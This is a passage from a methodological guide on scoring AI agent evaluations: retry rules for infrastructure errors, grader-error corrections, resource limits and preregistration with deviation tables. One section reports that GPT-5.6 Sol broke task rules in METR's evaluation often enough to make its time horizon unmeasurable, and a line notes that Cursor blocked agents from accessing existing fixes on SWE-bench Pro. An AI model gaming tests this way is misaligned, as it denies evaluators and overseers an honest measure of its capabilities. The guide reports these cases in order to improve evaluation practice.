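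Comparing error rates between conditions can show whether crashes depend on the agent. In the invented evaluation from earlier sections, agent A had 10 infrastructure errors in 200 runs and agent B had 2. If each of the 12 errors had been equally likely to hit either agent, a split this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, which is a reason to investigate A's errors. However, an agent with longer runs is exposed to more outages, so errors per hour are a fairer comparison than errors per run.

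*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested whether packages of written guidance, called skills, help agents. It ran 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, three times with skills and three times without, for 9,396 runs. Of these, 78 ended in errors without a score, 72 of them because a shell command exceeded its own time limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the OpenHands harness accounted for 51 of the 78 errors, which affected 9.8% of its runs, while 13 of the 18 combinations had none. Most of the other models using OpenHands also had none, so Sonnet's choice of commands is a plausible cause, although a slow machine during its runs could also explain the errors.

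A higher error rate can be the fault of the evaluator or of the model. In *MANGO Arena*, Luna's failures came from a limit of 20 requests per minute on the account, and they disappeared once the researchers' software kept to it. DeepSeek still had seven failures in the second round. Each had used exactly 12,000 output tokens and returned no visible text, which means the model had spent its whole allowance on hidden reasoning. Luna's failures were the evaluator's fault and DeepSeek's were largely the model's own, but the simulation had recorded both as missing orders, so they could be told apart only from the logs.

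The log can also show faults in runs that ended without an error. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), a simulated robot's vision service went offline. The agent answered that vision was down, and the grader marked the run as a failure. The researchers now treat any run with a connection error in this service as inconclusive, whatever its outcome, and run it again. It is sensible to apply the rule to successful runs too, because discarding only the failures would raise the score.

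Logs are less helpful if they don't show what the agent saw. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of agents that damage the systems they work on, found that its harness recorded some tool errors in the stored files but gave the agent an empty result instead. This did not affect the study's measurements, which compare the state of the system before and after, but a reader of the log could have blamed the agent for ignoring an error it never saw.

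Agents sometimes cause infrastructure errors themselves. *InfraBench* (2026) gives agents maintenance work on servers and networks, where one wrong command can disconnect the machine. It retries failures that occur before the agent starts and scores everything after that point. If the agent cuts a network route, the tests that need the route fail. If the damage stops the tests from running, the run scores zero and *InfraBench* reports it as uncovered. This rule prevents an agent from getting a retry by breaking its environment, but it also counts a provider outage halfway through a run against the agent.

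### What a retry does to the score

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, crashes with probability c and ends in a wrong result with probability w, where p + c + w = 1. As with timeouts, retrying until an attempt finishes gives a score of p / (1 − c), the same as dropping the crashed runs. A limit on the number of retries lowers the score. The first attempt succeeds with probability p. A second attempt takes place only if the first one crashes, so it adds c × p to the chance of success, a third adds c² × p, and so on. With at most m retries, the sum has m + 1 terms:

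score = p + cp + … + c^m × p = p(1 − c^(m+1)) / (1 − c)

A fraction c^(m+1) of the planned runs then still has no clean result, and this formula counts those runs as failures. For p = 0.4, c = 0.2 and w = 0.4, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count crashes as failures | 0.4 | 40% |
| Retry crashes once | 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.4 | 48% |
| Retry crashes up to twice | 0.48 + 0.04 × 0.4 | 49.6% |
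| Retry crashes until clean | 0.4 / 0.8 | 50% |
| Rerun every failure once | 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 | 64% |

Most of the effect comes from the first retry. Rerunning every failure raises the score much more because wrong results also get a second attempt. The resulting 64% is the chance of at least one success in two attempts. It cannot be an estimate of how often the agent succeeds in one attempt, because that score would be only 60% even if every crashed attempt would have succeeded on working equipment.

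The choice between 40% and 50% depends on what share of the crashed attempts would have succeeded on working equipment. If that share is q, the score without crashes would be p + cq, which equals 50% only if q is also 50%, the success rate of the attempts that finished. This is plausible if a power cut caused the crashes. But if the crashes happen mostly when a stuck agent starts heavier and heavier programs, q might be 10%, and the right score would be 42%. Retrying crashed attempts until they finish would then overstate the score by 8 points.

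The harness can also make this choice unnoticed. The harness in *No Task Fails Every Time* originally retried a whole run up to five times after any error, each time with a new random seed, and kept the last attempt. This "hidden resampling", as the study calls it, is particularly harmful in a study of damage, because an agent may damage the system before the error occurs and the retry would discard that evidence. The researchers limited the harness to one attempt and added a check that the setting still exists, so that a later update cannot restore the retries unnoticed.

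The formulas assume that each attempt starts fresh. *SWE-Residual* (2026), a test of how coding agents cope with another agent's unfinished work, restarts an interrupted run from a new copy of the same initial state. Resuming halfway is riskier if the agent acts on outside systems. Lin and colleagues, whose agents issue refunds and send documents, allow a limited number of retries for connection errors but never automatically repeat an action that changes something. If the connection fails after a refund has gone through, repeating the request could issue the refund twice.

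### Two tasks with different crash rates

Most evaluations combine many tasks, and crashes rarely fall evenly across them. Take two tasks with ten planned runs each. On the first, p = 0.9 and nothing crashes. On the second, p = 0.1 and half of the attempts crash. The expected results are:

| | Success | Wrong result | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Second task | 1 | 4 | 5 |

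The agent scores 10/20, or 50%, over all planned runs. If the evaluator drops the crashes and pools the remaining runs, the score is 10/15, or 67%. If the evaluator instead retries each run until it finishes, the success rate on the second task is 0.1/0.5, or 20%, and the average of the two tasks is 55%.

The rise from 50% to 55% comes from replacing crashes on the second task. Pooling the remaining runs adds another 12 points because the easy task then supplies 10 of the 15 runs instead of half. An evaluator who drops crashes can avoid this change in weight by scoring each task separately and averaging the scores, which also gives 55%. Neither method shows whether 20% is a fair score for the second task.

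### Retry settings in Inspect and MASEval

UK AISI's Inspect has several layers of retries with different defaults. *inspect eval-retry* lists the first four settings below, and *Eval Sets* describes the last.

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Request retries | Unlimited | Sends a failed model request again within the same run |
| Retry on error | None | Starts a run again after an error |
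| Fail on error | Stop at the first error | Sets how many failed runs the evaluation tolerates |
| Score on error | Off | Grades the state a failed run had reached, after any retries |
| Retry attempts in an eval set | 10 | Restarts a failed evaluation and keeps its completed runs |

Retrying a single request usually does little harm, because the agent's earlier work stays in place. The exception is a request that failed because of the model's answer. If very long answers time out, for example, each retry gives the model another chance to produce a shorter one. According to UK AISI's *Model Concurrency*, Inspect waits 3 seconds before the first retry, then progressively longer, up to 30 minutes. The OpenAI and Anthropic software packages also retry twice automatically.

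Inspect does not restart whole runs by default, but an eval set, which runs several benchmarks together, can have much the same effect. If a benchmark stops at an error, Inspect restarts it up to ten times, reusing the completed runs and repeating the rest. An evaluator who never turned on retries for runs may therefore publish something close to the "retry until clean" score. By default, an eval set also deletes the log files of failed attempts once the benchmark completes. Turning off this deletion is useful because those files show what went wrong.

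UK AISI warns that retries can shift the results. If a bug in the agent affects only certain inputs, those inputs get more attempts and so a higher chance of success. Its documentation advises checking afterwards that the results of retried runs do not differ significantly from the others. In the two-task example, retried runs succeed 20% of the time and the others 67%, but only because all the crashes are on the hard task. Within that task, both groups succeed 20% of the time. These rates would be the same even if the agent had caused every crash, because the check compares only attempts that finished. The check can therefore show that crashes are concentrated on certain tasks, but not whether the agent caused them.

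Inspect leaves errors out of the score by default. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four runs: one correct, one incorrect, one that ended in an error and one for which the judge model's verdict was unreadable. Inspect excludes the last two and reports 1/2. If the error occurred while the agent was working, the evaluator can choose to score that run on the state it reached. The score is then 1/3 if the partial result is incorrect. Counting all four planned runs would give 1/4.

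Inspect marks an agent's answer as incorrect if it does not follow the required format, but leaves the run unscored if the judge's verdict does not, which is fair. The counts shown beside the score can still hide unscored runs when an evaluator runs each task several times. If a task has one correct run and one unscored run, Inspect by default averages them to 1.0 and counts one scored task and none unscored, so evaluators have to calculate coverage from the individual runs.

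A grader failure can also give the agent a second attempt. If the judge's API fails in Inspect and the evaluator has turned on retries for runs, Inspect may repeat the agent's work along with the grading. *SWE-Residual* reruns the tests on the saved final state and repeats the agent's run only if that isn't possible.

Some runs hang every time. By default, Inspect restarts these runs if the whole evaluation crashes, and UK AISI notes that this can loop forever. The evaluator can set Inspect to record hanging runs as errors instead, and can limit how many it records this way so that a provider outage does not turn most of an evaluation into errors.

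The MASEval library counts errors by the agent as failures. By default, it leaves out errors in the environment or the simulated user, as well as timeouts. Its documentation includes code that reruns tasks that ended in environment errors, simulated-user errors or errors MASEval could not classify, and replaces the old results.

That code gives unclassified errors a second attempt before anyone knows who caused them, whereas Marin would leave undecided errors ungraded. It also selects results by task, so if each task has several runs, one crash causes the code to discard that task's clean runs too. The final list does not record the replaced runs, so an evaluator who uses the code should save the original results separately.

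### When the resource limit causes the errors

A retry is unlikely to help if the agent needs more memory than the container allows, because the same approach will hit the same limit again. Anthropic's experiment from February 2026 shows how much such limits can matter. The company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster and noticed that its scores did not match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks failed with container errors.

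The cause was the way the cluster enforced memory and processor limits. Such systems have separate settings for the amount they reserve for a container and the amount at which they kill it. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's recommended figure, so a brief spike in memory was enough to end a run. The leaderboard used a different provider that tolerated temporary spikes. Anthropic then compared the six resource settings mentioned earlier, which ranged from these strict limits to no cap.

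| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| As specified, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

The drop in errors from 5.8% to 2.1% was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the change in score over the same range was not (p = 0.40). Anthropic explains that most of the runs that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway, and reports seeing this in the data. In the retry formulas, this means q was low, so a retry rule that treated these crashes as bad luck would have been too generous. The scores alone are too noisy to confirm this, because they are also consistent with a rise of about 2 points, which is what we would expect if roughly half of the rescued runs had succeeded.

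Above three times the specification, the extra resources made the benchmark easier. Infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every run that avoided an infrastructure error had succeeded, more than 2 points of the gain must have come from other runs. With more memory, agents could take approaches that tight limits rule out, such as running demanding test suites. They succeeded much more often on tasks such as compile-compcert, which involves building a large piece of software. No rule for counting errors can correct for this, because no error was logged in many of the affected runs.

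The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 of its problems ten times each and found that five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Scores moved in the same direction for several Anthropic models, but the company has not rigorously tested models from other developers.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the resources reserved for a container and the limit at which the system kills it, with a gap large enough to absorb spikes but too small to change scores noticeably. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it considers a limit of three times the specification a reasonable compromise. It also advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the setups are documented and match. Agent B's 5-point lead over agent A would exceed that threshold but is smaller than the 6-point spread between the extreme settings.

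### How published evaluations handle these errors

| Evaluation | Runs without a usable result | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and colleagues, failure analysis | Roughly 27% | Left out |
| Li and colleagues | 78 of 9,396 (0.8%) | Scored as zero |
| Lin and colleagues, additional experiments | 11 of 2,073 (0.5%) | Left unscored, with coverage reported |

The breakdown of how Terminal-Bench agents fail excludes 27% of runs, a figure that does not apply to the benchmark's accuracy scores. The excluded runs ended in faults such as provider interruptions, login errors, container crashes and setup timeouts, so leaving them out is reasonable for a study of agents' failures. But with so many runs missing, the share of each type of failure could be quite different if some agents lost many more runs than others, and the overall figure does not show whether they did.

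*SkillsBench* scored errors as zero, which made almost no difference to its main result, a gain of 16.6 points from skills. Errors affected 1.0% of runs with skills and 0.6% without, so the gain would be between about 16.0 and 17.6 points however those runs had turned out. The effect is larger for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Excluding errors would raise its share of solved runs from 38.3% to 42.5% and move it from 12th to 8th among the 18 combinations. Most of the errors were commands that ran too long, so counting them as failures is easier to defend than counting outages would be.

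The 0.8% is also the share that remained after replacements. Li and colleagues reran unscored and rate-limited runs, and used a timed-out run only if no run with a clean pass or fail was available. This is close to the capped retry rule, under which a run counts as a failure only once the replacements are used up.

In their additional experiments, Lin and colleagues scored 689, 686 and 687 of the 691 runs planned for each of the three agents. The missing runs could therefore change an agent's overall success rate by at most 0.7 percentage points. The researchers score budget overruns and invalid tool calls by the agent as failures. When they compare harnesses in pairs, they count every unscored run as unsuccessful so that both harnesses are compared on the same cases.

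*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) documents its reruns particularly clearly. If the test setup decided the outcome of a run, the researchers repeated it with a clean account and the same configuration and task. The new run replaced the old one in the score, but both stayed in the records, and a table lists the reruns for each configuration out of its 882 runs. The researchers also reviewed all 1,910 exchanges with the simulated user and found that 11% of its decisions were wrong. No retry rule would have caught these errors, because the runs had ended normally.

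### A rule to set before the first run

The evaluator should decide how to treat infrastructure errors before seeing any scores, because the decision is harder to make fairly once everyone can see which agent a retry would help. The following rule would suit most evaluations.

| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Which errors to retry | Outages, rate limits, lost connections and failures before the agent starts |
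| Which errors to count as failures | Crashes that the agent's own commands caused within the published resource limits |
| How often to retry | At most twice, in every condition |
| Which attempt counts | The first one that finishes, whatever its result |
| If only the grader fails | Grade the saved final state again |
| What to report | Planned runs, attempts, errors by type, unscored runs and the score without retries, for each condition |

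Errors that fit neither of the first two rows stay unscored until someone has read the log, preferably without knowing which agent produced it. Two retries are enough for ordinary faults. If 5% of attempts crash independently, about one run in 8,000 will crash three times in a row. If many runs still have no result after two retries, that indicates a lasting fault, which the evaluator has to repair before continuing.

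Suppose the logs of the invented evaluation show that four of agent A's ten infrastructure errors came from installations that used up the container's memory. Under the rule, these four count as failures. The other six were outages, so those runs are retried. Three succeed, two finish without succeeding, and one crashes twice more. Both of agent B's errors were outages, and one of the two retries succeeds.

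| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Planned runs | 200 | 200 |
| Attempts | 207 | 202 |
| Infrastructure errors on the first attempt | 10 | 2 |
| Of these, caused by the agent | 4 | 0 |
| Unscored after two retries | 1 | 0 |
| Successes | 103 | 111 |
| Score | 51.5–52.0% | 55.5% |
| Score without retries | 50.0% | 55.0% |

Agent B leads by 3.5 to 4 points with retries and by 5 points without them.

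## Changing the rules after seeing the results

The retry rule that narrowed agent B's lead over agent A is reasonable, and an evaluator who had written it into the plan could apply it. But suppose the evaluator thought of the rule only after seeing agent A lose, and would not have looked for outages if A had won. The published scores would then depend partly on which agent the evaluator expected to do well, even if outages did cause every failure that was retried.

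### How a justified correction can bias a comparison

Suppose two equally good agents each succeed in half of their runs on average, and each is run 200 times. The evaluator hopes the first agent will win and publishes the scores if it leads. If it trails, the evaluator reviews its failures and corrects a few that the grader got wrong, which adds 2.5 points to its score. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is 5 points, so the first agent will come out ahead in about 69% of such evaluations instead of 50%. Every correction is right, but the result is biased because the evaluator reviews only one agent's failures, and only when that agent is behind.

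Psychologists have studied this problem for longer than AI evaluators have. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated researchers comparing groups that do not really differ. With one fixed analysis and the usual significance threshold, they find a false difference 5% of the time. The rate rises if they can make some choices after seeing the data and report whichever version shows a difference.

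| Choice left open | False findings |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Whether to collect 10 more observations per group | 7.7% |
| Which of two outcome measures to report | 9.5% |
| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three groups | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Most of these choices have equivalents in agent evaluations: an evaluator can add runs when a difference is not yet significant, choose between two scoring rules, or leave out a harness that performed strangely. Adding runs is the easiest to overlook, because more data usually improves a measurement. In another simulation, a researcher starts with 10 observations per group, tests after each new one, and stops at the first significant result or at 50 observations. The researcher finds a false difference 22% of the time.

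Simmons and colleagues demonstrated this with a real experiment, reporting that listening to a Beatles song made students nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). They then disclosed that they had recruited 34 students for three groups, dropped one group, checked the results after roughly every ten participants, and collected about a dozen measures, including the age of each student's father. The reported result was adjusted for father's age, and without that adjustment the difference was not significant (p = 0.33).

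They also looked at how about 30 psychology articles excluded implausible reaction times, a decision much like setting a time limit for an agent. Some researchers treated responses over 1,000 milliseconds as too slow, while others set the limit at 5,000. None of these limits is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can defend almost any of them after seeing how it affects the result.

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that multiple comparisons can be a problem even for a researcher who runs only one analysis. They compare a researcher who fixes the rules φ in advance and computes a result T(y; φ) from the data y with one who looks at the data, chooses rules that seem right for them, and computes T(y; φ(y)). Both perform one analysis, but the second would have used different rules if the data had come out differently. The usual error rates hold only if the rules would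 have stayed the same.

Even honest evaluators can let results influence their rules. An evaluator who sees that an agent lost 15% of its runs to timeouts may decide that the limit was too short and extend it. If the same agent had won, the original limit would have seemed fine. Because the evaluator didn't try both limits and pick the better score, they have no sense of having made a choice.

Choices about how to run and analyze an experiment can reverse a finding about language models. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether models show anchoring, the tendency of people to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question, treatment of outliers and other settings, the results ranged from strong anchoring to an equally clear effect in the opposite direction. A researcher who reported only a few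 of the combinations could have supported either conclusion. Vaccaro considers ordinary benchmarks less open to this problem because their tasks and metrics are fixed. Agent benchmarks fix the tasks but often leave time limits, retries and the treatment of refusals to the evaluator, so this reasoning applies only partly to them.

### Checking only the failures

The most common after-the-fact change is a correction to the grades. Evaluators tend to read failed runs rather than successful ones, because failures need explaining. Suppose an agent truly succeeds in 100 of 200 runs, and the grader marks 5% of the successes as failures and 5% of the failures as successes.

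| | Recorded as a pass | Recorded as a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 true successes | 95 | 5 |
| 100 true failures | 5 | 95 |

The raw score is 100 passes out of 200, or 50%. This is correct only because 5 runs were wrongly graded as failures and 5 were wrongly graded as passes. If an evaluator rechecks only the recorded failures, they fix 5 of the 10 wrong grades but raise the score to 105/200, or 52.5%, which is less accurate than the raw score. If they also recheck the recorded passes, they remove the 5 undeserved ones and the score returns to 50%.

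In general, let s be the true success rate, a the share of true successes that the grader fails, and b the share of true failures that it passes:

raw score = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b

score after checking only the failures = s + (1 − s)b

Checking only the failed runs always leaves the score too high by (1 − s)b, the share of all runs that were wrongly passed. The corrected score is still more accurate than the raw score if sa, the share wrongly failed, is greater than 2(1 − s)b. If the grader almost never passes bad work, the corrected score is only slightly too high.

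A one-sided check also does less harm to a comparison if evaluators apply it to every agent. With the same 5% error rates, agents that truly score 20% and 90% have raw scores of 23% and 86%, a gap of 63 points. After evaluators check both agents' failures, the scores are 24% and 90.5%, and the gap of 66.5 points is closer to the true 70. The comparison is least reliable when they check only one agent's failures.

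Published audits measure how often graders wrongly fail a run, but provide much less information about undeserved passes. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks in which agents operate websites or desktop software. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. The audit found that 15.3% of the failures were wrong. In 16 runs the agent had done the task but the grader rejected the result, and in 7 the task could not be completed, for example because a website required visitors to prove they were human.

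The 16 rejected runs should count as successes, while the impossible tasks should be removed from the evaluation for every agent. Neither correction alone would give a reliable score, because all 150 audited runs had been recorded as failures. Dong and colleagues state that their audit therefore cannot estimate how many recorded successes were wrong.

In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, the task writers explained why runs by GPT-6 Astra had failed, and a second group of reviewers checked the explanations. Nine of 168 runs had been wrongly marked as failures. The reviewers chose Astra because it was the best-performing model with a single-agent harness at the time. Reviewing the best model's failures is a sensible way to find faults in the tests. But if the evaluators credited Astra with the nine runs and reviewed no other model, its lead would grow for a reason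 unrelated to its ability.

Failures are still worth investigating, because the grader may be wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can revive old software, found 28 defects in its grading. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case. The defects caused the grader to reject correct work in 24 cases and accept incorrect work in 2. The real imbalance may be smaller, because wrongly rejected work is easier to notice. One error came to light only when three models produced identical output that disagreed with the reference answer. Undeserved passes give no such signal, since nobody investigates when a model's output and the grader agree.

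Reading every run is often impractical, but a random sample of passes and failures is enough to estimate the error rates. In the 200-run example, a reviewer could read 40 passes and 40 failures without knowing each run's verdict or which agent produced it. Two wrong grades in each sample would suggest about 5 errors in each direction. The estimate is rough, because 2 out of 40 is consistent with an error rate from about 1% to 17%. But it does show whether errors are much more common in one direction, which matters most for the score.

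### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR reported on an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the estimated 50% time horizon changed more than twentyfold depending on how one group of runs was treated. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half of the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR finds it using a fitted curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from task length.

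GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules of its tasks more often than any public model that METR had evaluated with the same type of harness. METR's standard method counts such runs as failures. It also calculated the result in two other ways:

| Runs that broke the rules | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
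| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

Leaving the runs out made the estimate least precise, because it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Those tasks largely determine where the curve falls to 50%, so without them the estimate depends on extending the curve from shorter tasks. The upper end of the interval was 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

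METR concluded that none of the three numbers robustly measures the model's capabilities. Two of them are also far above 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its current tasks unreliable. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgement is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from outside the evaluation. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, and said that it had not changed its conclusions as a result.

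The first and last rows work like the best and worst cases for missing runs. Nobody knows whether the model would have solved the tasks on which it broke the rules if it had followed them. If it would have failed them all, 11.3 hours is the right estimate, and if it would have solved them all, the higher figure is. The 71-hour estimate assumes that it would have done about as well as it did in its other runs on tasks of similar length, which is doubtful if it broke the rules mainly when it was stuck. The true figure could even be below 11.3 hours, because any rule-breaking that METR failed to detect still counts as success.

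If METR had published only one number, almost any choice would have been open to criticism. Leaving out the rule-breaking runs instead of applying the standard rule would have raised the estimate sixfold. There was a reasonable argument for doing this, because a run that breaks the rules is poor evidence of what the model can do within them, but METR would have made the change knowing its effect on the result. Keeping the standard rule and publishing only 11.3 hours would have avoided that problem, but readers would not have learned how much the estimate depended on the rule.

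The main objection to publishing all three is that people will quote whichever suits them; a company could advertise 270 hours, for example, while a sceptic cites 11.3. At least one news report, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, gave both estimates, explained why leaving the runs out did not help, and put METR's doubts in the headline. It also noted that 11.3 hours would place the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Only the estimate under the standard rule can be compared this way, because METR applied the same rule to the earlier models.

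Publishing all three estimates is better than choosing one, provided that the estimate from the rule set beforehand comes first and is labelled as such. Readers can then compare that estimate with those for earlier models and use the other two to judge how far to trust it. Alternatives of 10 and 13 hours would have confirmed the standard estimate, but alternatives of 71 and 270 hours mean that the evaluation did not measure what it was meant to. Changing the counting rule cannot fix this, so evaluators would need new runs in which the model stays within the rules, much as Cursor reran SWE-bench Pro after blocking access to the existing fixes.

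### Separate tasks for fixing and for scoring

Evaluators can make some changes only after an agent has run, because a new model often fails for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as a harness that parses its output incorrectly. METR makes most of these changes on a small development set of tasks, where it tries out the new model, chooses a harness and fixes the causes of spurious failures. It then runs each task in a separate, larger test set six times and uses those results to estimate the model's time horizon.

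Suppose an evaluator tries five harnesses on 20 development tasks, and each harness solves each task half of the time. With so few tasks, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of the five will score about 63% on average. Publishing that score would overstate the agent's ability by about 13 points. If the evaluator instead runs the winning harness on a fresh set of tasks, it will score 50% on average, because those tasks played no part in choosing it.

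Separating the development set from the test set works only if the evaluator stops making changes after moving to the test set, which is hard in practice. METR often has to restart runs because its equipment breaks or the test tasks need fixing. It also uses language models, keyword searches and people to flag test runs that may have broken the rules, and several human reviewers decide on any new grades. This review catches undeserved successes, while work on the development set mostly removes undeserved failures. An undeserved failure that occurs only in the test set could escape both, so a sample of ordinary failures from that set is worth reading too.

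Equal effort on each model also matters. If an evaluator spends two weeks adapting the harness to one model and an afternoon adapting it to another, the extra preparation raises the first model's score even when the evaluator uses a development set.

Benchmarks with few tasks may not be able to set any aside for development. *GameEngineBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on building features in a networked game engine, used the same tasks for development and final scoring. The researchers first tried out eleven configurations, read the failures, and revised the tests and instructions. They then froze the tests, had every configuration attempt all 110 tasks again, and counted only the 1,210 new submissions. Regrading these submissions reproduced every verdict, and the reference solutions passed in all 220 checks.

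The new runs remove the effect of luck in the first runs. But the researchers revised the tests after reading the failures of the same eleven configurations that they later ranked. If a revision made the tests accept an unusual approach that one of these configurations tends to use, that configuration will benefit again in the second round. A twelfth model with a different unusual approach would not get this help. Using separate tasks for development and testing protects against this better, but only if the faults on the two sets are similar.

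### What preregistration prevents

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data, including the analysis and the rules for excluding observations. Vaccaro proposes a template for experiments with AI agents in which researchers specify the exact model versions and prompts, the time and retry limits, and how they will treat malformed, refused and filtered responses. They also report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Testing fifteen prompts is not wrong, but readers should know that the registered prompt may be the one that gave the expected result.

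With such a plan, nobody can pass off a rule chosen after the results as one chosen before. Some evidence suggests that committing to a plan in advance changes what researchers report. The textbook chapter *Preregistration and Transparency* describes a review of trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Before US trials had to register their main outcome, 17 of 30 trials found a significant effect. Afterwards, 2 of 25 did. Other things may have changed over the same years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

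A plan can still contain a bad rule, and registering it does not improve it. An evaluator who preregisters that all infrastructure errors count as failures will follow the plan perfectly and still blame agents for outages. A vague plan allows almost as much freedom as no plan: "we will exclude invalid runs" leaves the important decision for later. A plan also doesn't stop researchers from departing from it, and most do. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, compared 27 preregistered psychology studies with their plans:

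| Departures from the plan | Studies |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Some, all disclosed | 1 |
| Some, at least one not disclosed | 24 |

Nine of the 24 studies disclosed none of their departures. Changes to the rules for excluding data, the closest equivalent to an evaluator's treatment of failed runs, were among the most frequent departures. Twelve studies changed these rules without fully disclosing it, and five disclosed every change. These were early studies from 2015 to 2017, when preregistration was new to psychology. But *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found a similar problem elsewhere. Only 28% of the studies in its small sample either followed their plan or disclosed every departure.

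Departures from the plan can also improve a study. *Preregistration and Transparency* gives the example of a researcher who did not foresee that some participants would arrive too drunk to do the task. Excluding them makes the test stricter. *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024) lists unforeseen events, errors in the plan and missing information among the situations that may call for a departure. Excluding runs from a corrupted container likewise improves an agent evaluation, even if the plan did not provide for it.

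Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper’s philosophy*, argues that preregistration no longer helps readers judge how strict a test was once researchers may deviate from the plan. If any change is acceptable with a good reason, readers must judge the reasons, and good reasons are easy to find afterwards. This is a serious problem when researchers only explain their changes, but it is less serious for agent evaluations because an evaluator can usually compute the score under the original rule as well. Readers can then see how the change affected the score without having to trust the reason for it.

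### A dated table of deviations

The practical remedy is a table with one row for each deviation, published next to the scores. Suppose the evaluator of agents A and B had planned to count every infrastructure error as a failure, and adopted the retry rule only after seeing the results. The row would read:

| Date | Original rule | New rule | Reason | Results known? | Scores, original rule | Scores, new rule |
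|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2026 | All infrastructure errors count as failures | Retry runs lost to outages, at most twice | Provider outages ended six of A's runs and two of B's | Yes, for both agents | A 50.0%, B 55.0% | A 51.5–52.0%, B 55.5% |

B leads under both rules, so a reader who distrusts the change can ignore it. If the change had reversed the order, the evaluator would need further runs before announcing a winner. The headline score should come from the original rule if that rule was defensible. If it was plainly broken, as with a grader that rejects correct answers, the corrected score should be the headline and the old one should stay in the table.

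The column on whether results were known sometimes needs more than a yes or no. Willroth and Atherton (2024), who designed a similar table for psychology, distinguish changes made before, during and after data collection, and separate researchers who have opened the data from those who already know the results. Evaluators of agents might add a category for people who have seen only pooled results. Someone who knows that 20% of all runs timed out, but not which agents those runs belonged to, can extend the time limit without deliberately favouring any agent.

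Willroth and Atherton's table also includes the original wording of the plan and an estimate of how much the change should matter to the reader. They advise researchers to report the planned analysis alongside the new one where possible. In 2011, Simmons and colleagues had likewise asked researchers who drop observations to also report the result with those observations included. The Leibniz Institute for Psychology's *PreReg* has a form for recording deviations that evaluators could adapt. METR already keeps a dated public list of updates to its time horizons, including a correction to its statistical model in March 2026.

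Reporting some of these changes is a formal requirement in medicine. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) says that a report of a randomised trial should include important changes made after the trial began, including unplanned outcomes and analyses, and the reasons for them. The EQUATOR Network's *Changes to trial protocol* adds that researchers should report when each change happened, because a change made after they know which patients received which treatment carries a different risk of bias.

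One of its examples shows why the timing matters. A heart trial had planned to compare deaths from all causes. The monitoring board noticed that fewer patients were dying overall than expected, so the trial would be too small to detect a difference. The trial's steering committee therefore added a second main outcome that combined deaths with hospital admissions for heart problems. The board's analysis was masked, meaning it did not reveal the treatment groups, so the committee could not tell which treatment the new outcome would favour.

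The requirement responds to a record of unreported changes much like the one in psychology. The EQUATOR Network cites a comparison of 102 trials with their original protocols, in which 62% of the reports had changed, added or omitted at least one main outcome. In a second group of 48 trials, main outcomes differed from the protocol in 40%, and none of the 150 reports in the two groups mentioned a change.

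Unlike the table above, the CONSORT item does not require the result under the original plan. A trial that changes its main outcome may not have the data to report both results. Agent evaluators usually have the data, because they can apply both the original and the changed rule to the same stored runs, so they have less excuse for reporting only one result.

Evaluators may worry that a long list of deviations will make their work look careless. In the *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, about 45% of researchers who had never preregistered a study worried that departing from a plan would damage their credibility, and 17% of those with experience of preregistration said that this had happened to them. Journal editors' responses suggest that failing to disclose a deviation is riskier. Willroth and Atherton asked 34 editors how a deviation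 would affect their view of a paper, on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Deviations explained in the paper averaged 3.3, and those discovered only in review averaged 1.3. The difference is large, although the editors were a small, self-selected group from the 170 invited.

### Evaluations that cannot be planned in full

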